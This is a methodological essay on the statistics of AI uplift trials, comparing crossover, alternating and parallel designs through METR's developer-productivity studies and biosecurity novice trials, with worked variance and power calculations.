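Zhang and colleagues describe a model with person and question terms for their analysis of participants' written notes, but they do not specify the model behind the 4.16 figure. For the notes analysis, they say they kept only questions with at least ten responses from at least five people, and then only benchmarks with at least eight such questions. Taken literally, these rules would exclude all six question sets and the coding tasks. "Question" may refer to something else, such as the reflection prompts that people answered after each task.

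### Many answers from few people

AI helps some people more than others because they write better prompts or notice more of its mistakes. Asking each of the ten novices more questions measures that novice's uplift more accurately, but it doesn't show how much AI would help someone outside the group.

Suppose N people each answer m questions, half with AI and half without. If σ²(answer) is the variance of one person's scores within a condition, each of that person's two averages has variance 2σ²(answer)/m, and the difference between them has variance 4σ²(answer)/m. The person's true uplift also differs from the average uplift, with variance σ²(uplift) across people. Adding the two variances and dividing by N gives

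variance of the estimated uplift = σ²(uplift)/N + 4σ²(answer)/M,

where M = N × m is the total number of answers. More answers shrink only the second part. The first part, due to differences in uplift between people, shrinks only with more people.

The table applies this to a study like Scale AI and SecureBio's. It assumes that σ(answer) is 40 percentage points, which is right for yes-or-no scores when people answer about 20% of questions correctly. Nobody knows how much uplift varied between the ten novices, so the table shows two possibilities.

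| People | Answers each | Total answers | Standard error, uplift varies by 10 points | Standard error, uplift varies by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 5.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 4.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 4.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |

If uplift varies by 20 points from person to person, 40 people who answer ten questions each give a more precise estimate than ten people could with any number of questions. Ten people also give only a rough idea of how much uplift varies, so if the analysis compares their individual uplifts, a 95% interval has to extend 2.26 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96.

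The formula assumes that everyone contributes the same number of answers. If two people gave 100 answers each and the other eight gave 25 each, differences in uplift between people would add as much variance to a simple average over answers as they would in a study of 6.4 people contributing equally.

Psychologists face the same choice between more people and more trials. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) applies a formula of the same form to an experiment in which a misleading cue slowed people's reactions by 51 milliseconds on average. The effect varied between people by about 41 milliseconds, and eight people with more than 50 trials each were enough for high power. Small groups work well when an effect is large compared with its variation between people.

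*How Many Participants?* (Miller, 2023) used data on 19 reaction-time effects to compare designs with the same total number of trials. Testing more people with fewer trials each gave higher power for 14 of the effects and lower power for one. For some effects, this was partly because the effect shrank as people practised. For instance, the difference in reaction time between real and made-up words fell to about half its original size after 100 trials.

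Too few questions can limit precision in the same way. In simulations of language experiments, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* (2024) found that power with 20 items stayed below 60% even with 96 participants. The novice study used 206 questions, so the number of questions was a much smaller risk to its precision than having only ten people.

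Those ten people were still enough to show that AI helped with these questions. If uplift varied by 20 points between people, the standard error for the 80 answers on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would be about 11 points, compared with an observed gap of 31 points.

The overall interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, may be too narrow if it came from a model with the same odds ratio for everyone. If it did, and the true ratio was about 6.9 for someone one standard deviation above average and 2.5 for someone one standard deviation below, allowing for this variation would widen the interval to about 2.3 to 7.4. That still excludes odds ratios close to 1, which would mean no effect.

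No formula can account for how typical the ten novices were. Most were in-person staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, and some participants in the two experiments had experience testing language models or writing prompts. That experience could make their uplift larger than an ordinary novice's, and the lack of a bonus could make it larger or smaller than a determined attacker's.

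Repeated observations are easy to mistake for separate people. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. That percentage and the others in the same table fit fractions of 77, but the whole study had only 57 people. The figures probably count people once for each benchmark they worked on, in which case one novice could be counted up to six times.

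### Fixed alternation instead of random assignment

Each novice alternated in a fixed pattern, answering one question with AI and the next without it. This guarantees nearly equal numbers of answers in each condition and spreads both conditions evenly over the two months, unlike Meta's hacking study, in which AI always came second. If a novice improved steadily by ten points over 40 questions, that improvement would make the two conditions differ by only about a quarter of a point, and the error would cancel out if half the novices started with AI.

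A fixed pattern of AI access can coincide with another pattern. Someone who started with AI and answered one question each morning and one each afternoon would never have AI in the afternoon, when they might be tired. Varying the starting condition between participants would balance this out, but the paper does not report how the team chose starting conditions.

The way people picked their questions could also have tied AI access to particular benchmarks. A shared spreadsheet directed them to whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks. If one person worked alone through six benchmarks in rotation, alternating AI access each time, they would always have AI for the same three benchmarks and never for the other three. Ten people working at different speeds would break up this rotation, though perhaps not completely. The question terms in the model would correct for some of the remaining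 pattern, but only through comparisons between different people.

Participants could also predict their next condition, so if they had any choice among the questions in a benchmark, they could have saved a difficult-looking one for a turn with AI. The study's rules limited this somewhat by directing them to a particular benchmark.

Fixed alternation also rules out the most straightforward exact test, which shuffles the AI and control labels and is valid only if the real labels were assigned at random. Only each person's starting condition could have been random here, which allows at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. Randomly assigning each question to AI or control, as METR did with tasks in its software trials, would have avoided these problems.

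### Two months of learning in both conditions

Frequent switching makes the estimate more sensitive to short-lived carryover, because every question after the first follows one from the opposite condition. If carryover lasts for one question and half the people start with AI,

expected estimate = τ − (1 − 1/m) × (λ_AI − λ_no).

With two questions per person, the multiplier is one half, as in a crossover. With 40, it is 0.975, so the estimate includes almost all of the differential carryover. If losing AI made people less willing to persist, as in some of the learning experiments, and lowered their chance of answering the next question by three points, the estimated uplift would be about three points too high.

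An error of that size would matter little here. Even if carryover had halved unaided accuracy on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, from 21% to the observed 10%, accuracy with AI would still be roughly double the 21%.

Lasting knowledge has a different effect. If an AI explanation of cell culture helps someone on every later question, it raises their scores both with and without AI, and most of the benefit cancels out of the comparison. But the explanation may help more when they work alone, since with AI they could simply ask again. The gap between the conditions would then shrink over the two months, as participants spent weeks studying biology questions, about half of them with AI. The study would therefore understate how much AI helps a true beginner.

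Growing skill at using AI would instead widen the gap. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first and perhaps succeed after six months of learning to use it. If uplift grew steadily from 10 to 20 points during the study, the estimate would be about 15 points, too high for a beginner and too low for someone with two months' practice.

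Zhang and colleagues do not report testing any of this. They tracked progress only within questions, by collecting each person's best guess every 30 minutes. Scores with AI rose during the allotted time on most benchmarks, while scores without AI barely changed. This shows that people gained from longer conversations with the models, but not whether they improved between their first question and their fortieth.

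An analyst could run a rough check on the data by adding terms to the model for each question's place in the person's sequence and for whether uplift changed along the way. The check would have little power. With 400 answers, the difference in uplift between the first and second months would have a standard error of about eight points, so only a change of 22 points or more would be reliably detectable. Any change might also have another cause, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through and the team added it to the study, though only 11% of participants used it. Restricting the analysis to data free of carryover, as is possible with the first session of a crossover, would leave only each person's first answer, or ten answers out of 394.

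## Randomizing tasks within each person: METR's software developer trials

The ten novices in the biology study switched conditions in a fixed pattern. In its trials of software developers, METR instead assigned each task to a condition by simulated coin toss, which avoids several of the problems with alternation. The first trial, in early 2025, gave a clear and surprising result. METR considers the data from the second unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Both trials measured productivity in ordinary programming, not misuse, but any trial that asks everyone to work without AI could have the same problem.

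### What METR did and found in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each one would take with and without AI. A coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

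The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They were allowed to use AI on 136 tasks but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of almost 40%. Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to how well the developers knew their projects, how large and complex the projects were, and how unreliable the AI was. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions because of this unreliability. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result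 to other kinds of programming or to later models.

### How forecasts and within-person comparison work together

Every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so most differences in speed between developers cancelled out. But a coin toss for each task does not guarantee an even split, and one developer ended up with nine tasks with AI and two without. METR had randomized the first 25 tasks in blocks, but stopped because the developers' task lists were too short.

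Differences between tasks were a bigger source of noise. Some took minutes and others took hours, and nobody did the same task twice. METR therefore used the developers' forecasts, made before the coin toss, as a covariate in this regression:

log(time) = a + τ × AI + b × log(forecast) + error,

where AI is 1 for tasks that allowed it and 0 for the rest, and the forecast is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI.

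Taking logarithms turns a percentage change into a fixed amount. A 19% slowdown adds about 6 minutes to a half-hour task and 46 minutes to a four-hour task, but it adds 0.174 to the logarithm of both times. A 2026 reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates the coefficient τ at 0.174 with a standard error of 0.08. Raising e to the power τ converts it back to a ratio of times, and e^0.174 is 1.19, a 19% slowdown. The 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.017 to 0.331, which converts to the published range of 2% to 39%.

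e^τ is the ratio of typical times with and without AI. It also equals the ratio of average times if AI does not change how widely times scatter around the regression's predictions. If AI made some tasks much faster and others much slower, the average time could rise by more than 19%. Becker and colleagues checked the regression's errors and saw no sign that its assumptions failed.

The raw averages differ by 34%, much more than the adjusted 19%. Becker and colleagues explain that the AI tasks happened to be harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others. But a 9% difference in difficulty would only bring 34% down to about 22%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the logarithms, which give less weight to a few very long tasks.

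According to Becker and colleagues, the forecasts substantially increased the trial's power, but they do not say by how much. Their correlations allow a rough estimate. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. By the 1 − ρ² formula, covariates that good remove 35% to 41% of the variance, which is equivalent to adding 53% to 69% more tasks. The median reduction in the 50 medical trials was 13%. Without the forecasts, the standard error of τ would have been about 0.10 instead of 0.08, and an estimate of 0.174 would not have been statistically significant. (The true gain could be somewhat different, because these correlations are for times in minutes and the regression uses logarithms. The 0.64 also comes from forecasts of time with AI, which the regression leaves out.)

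METR's main analysis did not include a separate term for each developer because these terms explained very little once the analysis accounted for the developers' time forecasts. This makes sense, because slower developers will tend to forecast longer times. Adding the terms gave a similar estimate.

The forecasts don't make up for the small number of developers. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI and the rest were faster, but 16 people are too few to show how the effect varies among developers in general. METR's main standard errors treat the tasks as separate observations, and resampling the developers as well as their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The 2026 reanalysis also estimates the result of repeating the trial with other people and tools, which could range from 55% less time to 193% more. This estimate relies on how much results vary between trials in medicine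 and economics, because a single trial provides no information about that variation.

### What could leak from one task to another

Carryover was a smaller worry here than in trials with novices. A developer who has spent five years on a project learns little from one more two-hour task, and fixing one bug rarely solves the next.

The coin tosses also reduced bias from effects that linger from one task to the next, such as annoyance at having just lost AI. The previous task was equally likely to have had AI whether or not the current one did, so a lingering effect would fall equally on both kinds of task and cancel out on average, unless it affected one kind more strongly. If the tasks had simply alternated between conditions, nearly all of the effect would have remained in the estimate.

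This protection requires task order to be unrelated to assignment, but METR let developers choose the order after they knew which tasks allowed AI. Developers could have done the no-AI tasks first, when they were fresh, which would make work with AI look slower. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out. Developers also sometimes worked on several tasks at once.

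Developers did learn some things from AI. One participant said that Cursor had found a function for testing code in their own project that they hadn't known about. They could then use that function on tasks without AI, so part of AI's benefit would show up as faster work on those tasks. Novices would make such discoveries much more often.

Growing skill with AI does not seem to have mattered much, since leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks of each developer gave a similar slowdown. The only developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer joined this group after correcting their reported experience, which brought the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues also point out that long use of AI could weaken people's unaided skills, making AI look better only because people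 had become worse at working without it.

METR checked 54 recordings of work done under the no-AI condition and found that developers had broken the rules by using AI in three of them. It had already excluded one participant for widespread cheating. Developers did not finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, but those who finished everything showed a similar slowdown of 21%.

### Why the second trial failed

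METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. METR still randomized by task but cut the pay to $50 an hour. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) then announced that the data gave an unreliable signal and that METR would redesign the study. The table compares the estimates in METR (2026), the full account, with the earlier estimate.

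| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The estimate for the new developers has a standard error of about 0.06 on the logarithmic scale, so it is more precise than the first trial's. Its weakness is the selection of developers and tasks it covers.

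More developers than in the first trial declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial had said afterwards that they would probably not join another for that reason. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

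The time spent on a task had become hard to measure because many developers now used AI agents and did unrelated work while the agent ran on its own. Counting the waiting time would make AI look slower than it was, while forgetting the minutes spent checking on the agent would make it look faster. Some developers also said that AI changed which tasks they attempted, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, so tasks that took the same time could involve different amounts of work.

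METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers, because the missing people and tasks are those for which developers expected AI to help most. It attributes the refusals mainly to these higher expectations, though the lower pay probably contributed.

Developers' expectations in the first trial were badly wrong overall, but they were right about which tasks AI would suit best. The slowdown shrank as the forecast benefit grew, and it disappeared on tasks where developers expected to save at least a third of their time. So the tasks that people withheld from the second trial were probably ones where AI helped more than average.

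How much the missing tasks and developers would raise the estimated speedup is a guess. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup over the whole dataset, and 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD arrived at about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those at the high end of the data. TFD does not offer this as a best guess, and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large difference. The true speedup could also be higher than 20%, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted, such as a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without.

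### Withheld tasks and unfinished tasks

These two kinds of refusal cause different errors. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that suit AI best, the average over the remaining seven is 13%. The trial still gives an unbiased estimate of the saving on those seven tasks, but that estimate is too low for all ten.

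Unfinished tasks bias the comparison because developers abandon them after learning whether they can use AI. Suppose AI makes no difference, and half the tasks in each condition take one hour and half take three, for an average of two hours. If developers abandon half of the three-hour tasks when they cannot use AI, the average time for the remaining tasks in that condition falls to 1 hour 40 minutes. AI then appears to make tasks take 20% longer. Adjusting for developers' forecasts would correct this only if they had foreseen which tasks would take three hours.

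A larger trial does not reduce either error. A team can count unfinished tasks, but tasks that developers withhold do not appear in the data, and METR learned of them only by asking.

### What METR has tried since

The February account lists six alternatives. One is a parallel design, in which METR would assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. This would stop developers from picking tasks with the coin toss in mind, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to comply. METR could also set the tasks itself.

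Other approaches don't use an experiment. METR's *Notes* include an attempt to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains, using 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with a coding agent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Nobody had to give up AI for this assessment, but without a randomized comparison, the share credited to AI depends on judgement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most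 informative.

METR's newest experiment still uses randomization but has no condition without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gave each participant eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. Some participants, chosen at random, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the others used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

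Nobody in this pilot could withhold a task or had to work without AI, but the 1.8 compares only two models on one task. The total benefit of Fable 5 would be 1.8 times whatever Opus 4.6 adds over no AI, which the pilot did not measure. The pilot also did not compare each person with themselves. That would take a second task, because people do much better on a task they have already seen, as *we need to get serious about uplift studies* warns.

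### Would paid novices refuse too?

METR's second trial shows that people who dislike working without AI can decline to join a within-participant trial, withhold the tasks they most want to use AI for, or give up partway. Trials of dangerous skills usually recruit novices and assign the tasks, which changes some of these problems.

Task withholding mostly disappears when participants bring no tasks of their own. These participants also have less at stake than METR's developers, for whom working slowly without AI delayed projects they cared about. A novice paid by the hour to answer virology questions loses nothing by answering slowly. The ten novices in the biology study worked under these conditions for two months.

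People may still refuse to join a crossover trial, and switching to a parallel design would not prevent this. Volunteers for a crossover know they will spend half their time without AI, while volunteers for a parallel trial have an even chance of never having it. METR's expectation about assigning whole developers suggests that people would find the parallel design worse. In either design, those who refuse are likely to be heavy users of AI, who may benefit most from it, so a trial without them could underestimate what a practised user could do with a dangerous model. A team can check for this by describing the conditions only after people have expressed interest, then recording how many withdraw and how much those people use AI.

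The most likely problem with novices is that they quit partway. Some may only skip problems, as people did in Liu and colleagues' experiments after losing AI. Quitting is easier to handle when researchers set the tasks and grade the answers. METR measured time, and an abandoned task has no completion time, but a graded task always has a score, even if it is zero. A team can therefore fix a time limit and count every task it assigned. Zeros from people who stop trying when they don't have AI would still exaggerate the uplift, so it helps to pay for effort or results in both conditions.

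Novices' forecasts may be less useful than the developers' were, because someone who has never grown cells has little idea how long it takes. Forecasts are also less necessary if everyone does the same few tasks, since the differences in difficulty are then the same for everyone. When tasks vary, experts' difficulty ratings or scores from a pilot could replace these forecasts.

If people did refuse to work without AI, a team could copy METR's pilot and compare a new model with an older one that is already public. That comparison would help a developer decide whether to release the new model, because it measures how much the release would add to what people can already do. But finding no difference would not show that the new model is harmless, because the older one might already provide dangerous help.

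## The designs compared on one trial of 60 people

The trials described so far differ in size, tasks and outcomes, so their results cannot show which design is best. This section instead applies each design to the same imagined trial of 60 people. Without carryover, the smallest effect a crossover can detect is less than half the size of the smallest a plain parallel trial can detect. A modest amount of differential carryover cancels this advantage, and a much smaller amount is enough to make the crossover's confidence interval misleading.

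### How the real trials differ

| Trial | People | What the team randomized | Strata or covariates | Order of conditions | Main threat to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology planning | 100 | People | Strata by expertise | One condition each | Imprecision |
| Active Site, laboratory work | 153 | People | Strata by preferred session | One condition each | Too few successes |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, coding | 47 | People | None reported | One condition each | About 15 people per task |
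| Meta, hacking | 62 | Order of the target computers | Separate groups by expertise | Always without AI first | Practice |
| Harvard, physics lessons | 194 | Who had AI first | Test before each lesson | Half with AI first | Carryover |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, biology questions | 10 | At most, the starting condition | None reported | Alternating | Few people, and two months of learning |
| METR, software | 16, then 57 | Tasks | Forecasts of task time | Mixed | Few developers, then withheld tasks |

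These trials were all small, and most made little use of what the team could have learned about participants beforehand. OpenAI, Active Site and Meta tested their main results without adjusting for any earlier score, while METR adjusted for developers' forecasts.

The most likely problem in the parallel trials is imprecision, which readers can see from the width of the confidence interval. In most of the within-participant trials, the most likely problem is bias, which a confidence interval does not measure.

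### Minimum detectable effects

Suppose a trial has 60 participants and an outcome with a standard deviation of 1, so effects are in standard deviations. Differences between experts and students account for 20% of the variance. The correlation between a pre-test and the outcome is 0.6, and so is the correlation between two outcomes from the same person.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. The last column therefore gives each design's power to detect a true effect of 0.4.

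| Design | Variance of the estimate | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Power for an effect of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain parallel | 4/60 = 0.067 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 34% |
| Stratified by expertise | 4 × 0.8/60 = 0.053 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 41% |
| Adjusted for a pre-test | 4 × 0.64/60 = 0.043 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Crossover, no carryover | 2 × 0.4/60 = 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 93% |

The 0.64 in the pre-test row is 1 − 0.6², and each minimum is 2.8 times the standard error. (Small-sample corrections would raise all four minimums by 2% to 3%.)

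A plain parallel trial would need 300 people to match the crossover's precision, and one with the pre-test would need about 190. With 60 people, all three parallel designs have less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4.

The ranking depends on the correlations. A pre-test correlation of 0.6 is optimistic for a short quiz, and at 0.4 the pre-test design's minimum detectable effect would be 0.66, no better than stratifying. Combining the pre-test with stratification would lower the minimum to about 0.52 if the pre-test still had a correlation of 0.6 with results within each stratum. If changing the topic between sessions lowered the correlation between a person's two results to 0.4, the crossover's minimum would rise to 0.40, still well below that of any parallel design.

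### How much carryover cancels the advantage

Differential carryover biases a crossover estimate by half its own size. To compare a biased estimate with an unbiased one, statisticians often use the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The pre-test design has essentially no bias, so its mean squared error is just its variance, 0.0427. If the differential carryover is d, the two designs are equally accurate when

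0.0133 + (d/2)² = 0.0427.

This makes (d/2)² equal to 0.0294, so d/2 is 0.17 and d is about 0.34 standard deviations. Typically, the crossover design gives the estimate closer to the truth when d is below this break-even point, and the pre-test design does when d is above it.

The correlations do not change the break-even point much. It would be 0.38 if both were 0.4, and 0.26 if both were 0.8. The size of the trial matters more, since the break-even point halves to 0.17 with 240 people instead of 60.

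A team that uses the crossover right up to the break-even point will publish misleading confidence intervals. The usual 95% interval extends 0.23 either side of the estimate with or without carryover, because it accounts for chance variation between people and sessions but not for bias.

| Differential carryover | Bias | Typical error | How often the 95% interval contains the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
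| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 42% |

At the break-even point, the crossover's typical error equals that of the pre-test design. But its interval is only a little over half as wide, and it misses the true effect about a third of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would also at this point report a significant effect about a third of the time. The interval contains the true effect less than 90% of the time once differential carryover passes about 0.15. Five of the six estimates from the learning experiments were larger than 0.15 in either direction, and two were larger than 0.34.

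A team can correct for this by setting a limit in advance on the largest plausible differential carryover and extending the interval by half that limit at each end. If the limit is 0.2, the interval becomes the estimate plus or minus 0.33, compared with 0.40 for the pre-test design. If the limit is 0.4, which is reasonable for a crossover that stays on one topic, the interval is plus or minus 0.43, slightly wider than the pre-test design's despite the crossover's much smaller standard error.

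A crossover is the better choice when the team has good reason to expect differential carryover below about 0.2, for example because participants already know the general methods and the second task is on an unrelated topic. A parallel trial with a good pre-test is safer for novices who would do two similar tasks.

### Counting sessions instead of people

The comparison so far favours the crossover because it takes two sessions from each person, or 120 in total, while the parallel designs take only 60. A parallel trial could also give everyone two tasks, both with AI or both without it.

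When a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a variance of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, so the variance of the estimated uplift is 4 × 0.8/60 = 0.053. Doubling each person's work therefore improves precision only as much as stratifying by expertise did. Adding a pre-test that has a correlation of 0.6 with each score improves precision much more, lowering the variance of the average from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44.

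The 120 sessions could instead be split among 120 people, one each. The table compares these designs, not counting time for the pre-test. The last column gives the differential carryover at which the crossover would be only as accurate as the design in that row.

| Use of 120 sessions | People | Minimum detectable effect | Break-even carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover, no carryover | 60 | 0.32 | |
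| Parallel, two tasks each | 60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Parallel, two tasks each, with pre-test | 60 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Parallel, one task each | 120 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Parallel, one task each, with pre-test | 120 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The crossover still has the lowest minimum, but much less carryover is enough to cancel its advantage. If suitable people are scarce, the fair comparison is with a design that uses two tasks and a pre-test, and a carryover of 0.25 cancels the advantage. If people are easy to find and laboratory time or grading is the tighter limit, a carryover of 0.18 is enough.

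The two-task parallel design also measures a slightly different effect. People in its AI arm keep the model for both tasks, so whatever they learn from the first session counts as part of the effect of having AI, whereas in a crossover the same learning is a source of bias. An attacker with access to a model would presumably keep it, so the effect measured by the parallel design may be more useful in a trial of dangerous skills.

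### What published advice adds

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring AI literacy and expertise before randomization and, in trials of fewer than 500 people, randomizing in blocks within strata. In the imagined trial, splitting each measure into two levels would make four strata of about 15 people each, which is manageable. But AI literacy probably predicts results mainly in the AI arm, so stratifying by it may add less precision than stratifying by expertise.

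Another guideline is to measure performance on a task before randomization and use it as a covariate. By the calculations above, this will probably help a small trial more than stratifying if the covariate's correlation with the outcome is well above 0.45, the level at which the two would help equally here.

The guidelines also set a stricter significance threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, 0.5% instead of 5%. This raises every minimum detectable effect by about 30%, to 0.94 for the plain design, 0.75 with the pre-test and 0.42 for the crossover. A parallel trial would need about 330 people, or 210 with the pre-test, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4.

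According to an example in the guidelines that matches the imagined trial, a trial with 30 people in each arm has less than 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4. This is true at the stricter threshold, where the power is about 10%, but the power is 34% at the usual threshold.

The threshold is stricter because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. That makes sense for claims that AI improves productivity. But in a trial of dangerous skills, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes that mistake more likely.

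None of the 33 guidelines covers crossover designs. They call for checking whether learning or task order affected the results, but such a check is too weak to make a small crossover safe. With 60 people, the standard test for differential carryover has a standard error of 0.46 standard deviations, so it would reliably detect only a differential carryover of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, nearly four times the break-even point.

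The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave similar advice about AI literacy. They suggested stratifying by experience with AI, training everyone before the trial, and controlling for AI skill in the analysis. Controlling for skill is safe only if the team measures it before randomization.

Paskov and colleagues left statistical estimation out of their classification of problems because, they say, practitioners had difficulty with defining effects, establishing their cause and generalizing from them. But precision was probably also a problem in many of these trials, since a plain parallel trial of the median size, 110 people, has a minimum detectable effect of 0.53 standard deviations.

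*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It mainly covers question sets that models answer on their own, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. The appendix suggests recording participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI, and testing their cognitive abilities, so that the analysis can control for them. In Active Site's trial, a reasoning test best predicted success at cell culture, which supports this advice.

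The appendix also recommends offering the same AI training to both arms, since training only the AI arm might teach those participants some of the science too. It recommends that teams be clear about what a small trial does and does not have the power to show.

### Do uplift trials need statistical power at all?

Some researchers reject the aim of precise estimates. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, they tried to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and make the bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI completed every stage at the first attempt,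 compared with one of the five without it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather describe in detail how AI changes what people do, giving observations of behaviour as much weight as the numbers. They add that regulators and designers do not currently use these studies for "go/no-go" decisions that need a single clear answer.

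Their pilot shows why description is valuable. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A success rate would not have revealed this error, which led the researchers to suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

Variation between people is a reason to report uncertainty, but a trial should still estimate an effect. Random assignment lets a standard error account for that variation, and even a trial with little power can report a useful interval. In the Los Alamos pilot, first-attempt success was 40 percentage points higher with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 points worse to 73 points better (calculated here from the published counts). Reporting this interval is more informative than calling the result "consistent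 with uplift", because the interval shows how little a trial of ten people can establish.

Some decisions do depend on these trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons in its own trials, and that this contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation in 2025. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of a decision rule, in which a model moves to a higher risk category if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is that the model raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

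A rule like that needs more than a point estimate. Suppose a plain parallel trial of 60 people measures success or failure, and about half the participants succeed. The standard error is 13 percentage points, so an estimate of 20 points has a 95% interval from about −5 to 45. The estimate is below the 30-point threshold, but the data are compatible with no uplift and with uplift far above 30 points. If the team compared only the estimate with the threshold, a model with a true uplift of 40 points would fall below it about 22% of the time.

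For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval is often the most useful part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* uses it to argue that AI probably did not multiply success on a typical task by more than 2.6. But ruling out a given uplift takes a fairly large trial. If the true uplift were 10 points, a plain parallel trial would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of producing an interval entirely below 30 points.

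Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a different rule for sample size, in which the AI arm is about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which they consider enough to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. But 100 people would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance would require about 300. Without a control arm, seeing one success would also not show that AI caused it.

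They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI. Active Site's main outcome was like this, and its nine successes provided little information about the size of any effect. Another of their suggestions avoids this problem by dividing a task into independent stages, so that someone who fails one stage can still attempt the next. Observers would then see every participant at every stage, and the team could add up the stage results into a score that varies between people. A trial designed for better description could therefore also produce a more precise estimate.
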